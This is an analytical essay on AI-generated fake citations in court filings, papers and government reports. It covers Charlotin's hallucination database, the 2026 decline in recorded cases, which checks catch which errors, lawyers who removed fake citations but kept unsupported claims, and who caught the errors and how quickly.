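In 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations after noticing how little data there was. The database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to the non-profit Free Law Project's guide *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

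Charlotin counts decisions, each of which may concern a single fake case or dozens. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, except for some judicial decisions where somebody alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 Canadian decisions. The true number is probably higher, because the court didn't identify the fakes in 54 of those decisions.

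The database can't include errors that nobody noticed or errors that a judge noticed but chose not to write about. In a Kansas case, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court didn't establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran his own citation-checking software on the brief and found at least two, along with several misrepresentations.

Other lists give different totals. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases in early June 2026. Lexis and Westlaw, the two main legal databases, attach a warning to decisions that discuss hallucinated authority. Lexis had 889 of these decisions and Westlaw had 797. The lists differ most for state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases, Lexis 216 and Westlaw 152.

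Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That is fair for the cases he can see, given that American courts receive tens of millions of new cases a year, but we can infer little from it about the errors that nobody caught.

### Why the count fell in 2026

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had recorded only 117 for the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

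Some evidence supports this. TechInsider, a Russian magazine, describes a Stanford study that tracked the known weaknesses of language models over time and found that the newest models almost never invent references. Lawyers also don't seem to be using AI less. Another Stanford study, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, looked for signs of AI in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints written with AI help rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If lawyers elsewhere did the same, fakes per AI-assisted filing must have fallen faster than Charlotin's count. However, such estimates can depend heavily on the detector's settings. Changing one setting raised the share of complaints flagged from roughly 10% to 98%, and the researchers had to calibrate their figures against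 filings with documented hallucinations.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures seem to be based on decision dates, and he often learns of decisions late. On 29 December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at about 712. Robert's figures imply that the database now has 944 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin seems to have added about a quarter of them since late December. If he finds 16% more decisions for the third quarter of 2026, its total will match the second quarter's current figure. The fourth quarter's drop is larger. At the pace of its first 54 days, it would end with about 200 cases, little more than half the third quarter's total, but Charlotin has had the least time to find decisions from the most recent weeks.

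Charlotin may also be looking less hard for cases. In December 2025, when he was adding five or six a day, he told Bloomberg Government that keeping the database up was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

More checking by lawyers would lower the count too. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to certify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A federal court in Georgia ordered one lawyer to swear, with every document he files there, that he has personally checked all its citations and quotations. If such measures explain the fall, it came from checking details rather than from better models. Macintosh Zheng, who is building a citation checker, doubts that certificates will help much when people file without lawyers, because someone who doesn't know that AI invents cases will sign in good faith.

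A less comforting explanation is that models now cite real cases but misdescribe them, an error fewer people notice. Elrod's remark in *Fletcher* that the problem now often takes this form is consistent with that. Testing the idea requires counts of each type of error over time, and nobody seems to have published any. Charlotin does label his entries by type, however. In a block of 50 entries for decisions from 13 to 26 January 2026, 47 involved at least one fabricated case. Twenty-three involved a false quotation or a misrepresented source, and 20 of those also involved a fabricated case.

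So in January, courts rarely wrote about the subtler errors alone. This may be because those errors seldom occur without fake cases, or because people seldom catch them without fake cases. An opponent who finds that a cited case doesn't exist has good reason to read every other citation in the brief closely, which may lead them to a false quotation nearby. If fake cases disappear, opponents will no longer have that warning.

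An example with invented numbers shows how the total could mislead. Suppose courts and opponents catch 80% of briefs that cite a fake case, but only 20% of briefs whose only fault is misdescribing a real one. In one quarter, 400 briefs cite fake cases and 100 only misdescribe real ones, so 340 end up in the database. In a later quarter, the numbers are 200 and 300, so 220 end up there. The count falls by about a third, although 500 briefs were wrong in each quarter.

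Better models probably explain part of the fall in fake cases. Charlotin's totals don't show whether misdescribed cases have become more common, so I would not conclude that subtler errors have replaced fake cases.

### Which check catches which mistake

Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes by what can catch them. The last column below adds what the checker needs.

| Mistake | What catches it | What the checker needs |
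|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Citation Lookup, a free tool | An internet connection |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | A careful read of the case | Time and some legal knowledge |
| A later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, which lists what later happened to a decision | Usually a paid subscription |
| The brief gives up or leaves out a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Knowledge that no database has |

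These are close to the four levels of check described earlier, except that Hicks has no separate row for false quotations.

Citation Lookup takes the user to the cited case. It handles one citation at a time, so if someone pastes in a paragraph, it looks up only the first. Software developers can check an entire brief at once against more than 18 million citations. Hicks says the tool doesn't test whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

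A model may give an invented case the volume and page number of a real one, as ChatGPT did with "Varghese". According to UNC Law Library, Lexis and Westlaw have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation. A user checking whether the case exists will accept the fake if they see that the link works and don't compare the names.

For a few days in 2023, the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw both contained the full text of the fake "Varghese" opinion, which Castel had attached to his ruling as a warning. They had turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases. They then replaced the text with an image that a search can't find. By June 2026 only one other court, Elrod's, had cited "Varghese", in a decision disciplining a lawyer over fake citations.

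A real but irrelevant case is harder to catch. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that such a case will pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, and a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. Giving the model access to real cases doesn't prevent this kind of error. Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that specialised legal research tools, which search real cases before answering, still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their tests.

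The company Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, has tested how well models write briefs, using case law and federal court filings from Free Law Project's collections. According to Hicks's summary, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points their client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases they cited were real. A citator would catch the decisions that had been set aside but not the dropped arguments, and a concession can state the law accurately and still lose the case. Hicks doesn't say how often any of these faults occurred.

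### Deleting the fake and keeping the claim

Some lawyers have responded to a failed check by removing the detail that exposed the error. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over advance payment of legal fees, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used AI to revise the brief, and filed a corrected one. The judge recounted that the lawyer had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false statements (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*).

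For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that the financial interests of people who run a company are almost always aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not state that principle. The plaintiffs' lawyer insisted that his authorities "are real", which did not address whether they supported his claims. The defendants, who had read the cases, reported the remaining errors on the day he filed the correction.

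Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) uses the court's orders to give a timeline of *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The plaintiffs' first brief, filed on 31 January 2025, cited two nonexistent cases. The defendants pointed these out on 4 April. That same day, the plaintiffs filed another brief citing seven more nonexistent cases. On 2 May they filed a brief that cited a further six and included invented quotations from real sources.

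They filed amended briefs on 26 May, after the defendants had asked for sanctions. They had removed the fake cases and quotations but kept the statements of law that relied on them, now without citations. In one place, they had removed only the quotation marks. Judge Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the judge also found that the amended briefs still misstated the law. The amended briefs were harder to check than the originals because a reader who doubted a statement no longer had a source to look up.

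Clarke dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and fined the lead lawyer $15,500, using a scale that an Oregon appeals court had set nine days earlier. The scale is $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The larger fine applies to the errors that take more work to find, though the appeals court may not have intended this.

Other corrections have failed even to cite real cases. Masnick (2026) reported in June that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more fake cases. Another federal appeals court warned the same month that replacing a fake case with a real one isn't enough if the lawyer doesn't admit that the first was a hallucination. A lawyer who searches for a real case to support an existing sentence is working backwards, because the sentence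 never came from a source.

### Lawyers and judges who missed the errors

In May 2026, a lawyer's check failed to catch fake quotations in a motion filed in a lawsuit over layoffs at FEMA, the US disaster agency. Jason Greaves, a partner at a law firm, had used Claude to draft the motion. He sent the draft to an associate for fact-checking and looked over the cited cases himself. He said he reviewed the cases "generally to confirm their applicability" but didn't double-check the quotations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*. Checking them would have required only a text search, not the legal training needed to judge whether a case applies.

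The *Leiske* brief was also checked, by a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The lawyer who signed it chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and more than 200 of the firm's employees had completed its AI ethics training. He didn't read the authorities himself or look at the citations again after the review. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its policies and training.

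Having more lawyers doesn't help catch false details if each relies on the others to check. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers on the same side all broke the rules by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authority.

Judges have missed fake cases too. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia ruling for a party who seems to have relied on invented cases. An appeals court threw the ruling out. Charlotin's January entries include an Indian case in which the judge relied on four fabricated decisions.

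A man without a lawyer found fabricated quotations in a federal prosecutor's brief. He was suing the US Defense Department over its coverage of weight-loss drugs, and his reply pointed out the quotations and said the brief also misrepresented what several cases had held. The court checked and agreed with him in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). The prosecutor had blamed the "inadvertent filing of an unfinalized draft document", according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*. The case shows that a motivated layperson can check whether a decision supports a claim, though one case can't show how often laypeople succeed.

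Opposing lawyers have a similar motive because they can recover money. Bloomberg Government reported in 2025 that they had begun asking to be paid for the hours they spent on AI-tainted filings. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. In *Couvrette*, the two lawyers on the losing side owed about $95,000 of the defendants' fees.

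### Papers, medicine and government reports

Peer reviewers are specialists, but few look up the references, because they are rarely paid and their job is to judge the research. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated references. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of these. The audit is more informative than a list of scandals because it covered papers whether or not anyone had complained about them.

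Yin found that the invented references were spread thinly over many papers, which makes them hard to find by sampling. The papers averaged 44 references each. If one of the 44 is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has an 11% chance of finding it, so software that looks up all 44 is much better suited to the job.

Audits of AI conference papers found that AI researchers also miss invented references. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference and reported in January 2026 that about 1% of them contained invented references, roughly 100 references in all. Several reviewers had assessed each paper. Yusuke Sakai and colleagues found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, mostly in 2025. These findings suggest that the NASA scientists who overlooked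 invented citations in answers about their own papers were not unusual.

The best-known medical error is in Google's 2024 paper on its Med-Gemini models, which included an AI-written report on a brain scan that mentioned an old stroke in the "basilar ganglia". No such structure exists. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain, and the basilar artery is a blood vessel at its base. The paper had more than 50 authors, but it was Bryan Moore, a neurologist who wasn't one of them, who noticed the mistake. The Verge reported it in August 2025, over a year after the paper appeared. A non-specialist could have looked the term up, but would have needed some reason to doubt it. Google said that "basilar" was a common transcription error that the model had learned from its training data, so a web search might well have found other examples and reassured the searcher.

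In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of its automated welfare penalties, written by the consultancy Deloitte under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review attributed a book to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and got the judge's name wrong. Deloitte and the government department had both missed these errors, which became public in August. Deloitte later refunded part of the fee and disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system.

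Journalists caught a similar case in the United States. In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again commission, a government body, published a report on children's health. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies it cited didn't exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, told the reporters that she hadn't written the paper listed under her name. NOTUS also found that the report had misdescribed some real studies. The White House blamed the errors on formatting, though some of the report's links contained a marker typical of ChatGPT's output.

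Such cases have continued. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collected five in which AI-generated text or citations had slipped into official or semi-official documents. The same month, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (Hale, 2026) reported hallucinations in a consultancy's report on AI.

### Whether the conclusions were wrong too

A fake detail did not always mean a wrong conclusion. The *Leiske* plaintiffs won the dispute in which they filed their defective brief. Google said the meaning of the brain-scan report was unchanged, the Australian department kept Deloitte's recommendations, and the NeurIPS organisers said a bad reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper. *Leiske* is the strongest of these examples because a judge decided it, while the others come from organisations defending their own work.

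In places, Deloitte's corrected version replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claim hadn't come from any particular source. The claim might still be true, but readers had been told it had evidence when it didn't. In *Mata*, the fake cases supported a losing argument, and Castel dismissed the lawsuit because it was filed too late.

These examples are too few and too mixed to show how much a fake citation should lower confidence in a conclusion. Comparing the loss rates of briefs with and without fake citations wouldn't show this either, because most fake citations come from people without lawyers, who tend to lose more often anyway.

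### Who caught the errors, and how quickly

The table compares the cases for which both the person who caught the error and the approximate delay are known.

| Case | Detail | Level of check | Who caught it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, 2023 | Case citations | Existence | Opposing lawyers | 2 weeks |
| *Couvrette*, first brief | Case citations | Existence | Opposing lawyers | 9 weeks |
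| *Leiske*, first brief | Citations, quotations, statements of law | Existence and support | Opposing lawyers | 5 days |
| *Leiske*, corrected brief | Statements of law | Support | Opposing lawyers | Same day |
| *Fivehouse* | Quotations and holdings | Support | Opponent without a lawyer | By his next brief |
| NeurIPS papers | References | Existence | Detection company | About 4 months after acceptance |
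| Med-Gemini paper | Name of a brain structure | Existence | Outside neurologist | Over a year |
| Deloitte review | Book title, quotation | Existence and support | Legal academic | About 7 weeks |
| US children's health report | References | Existence | Journalists | 1 week |

How quickly an error was caught seems to have depended more on whether anyone had a reason to look than on how hard it was to find. Finding the false statements in the corrected *Leiske* brief required a careful reading of the cases, but they lasted less than a day because the other side was already suspicious. "Basilar ganglia" lasted more than a year, although one lookup in an anatomy textbook would have exposed the error. The children's health report had no opponent in court, but it was politically contentious and reporters checked its references.

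In every row of the table, someone outside the organisation that produced the document caught the error. This is partly because errors caught internally rarely become public. None of the errors in the table is an omission. Harvey's test suggests that AI-written briefs leave out good arguments, but the opposing lawyers who catch fake citations have no reason to point out an argument that would have helped the other side.
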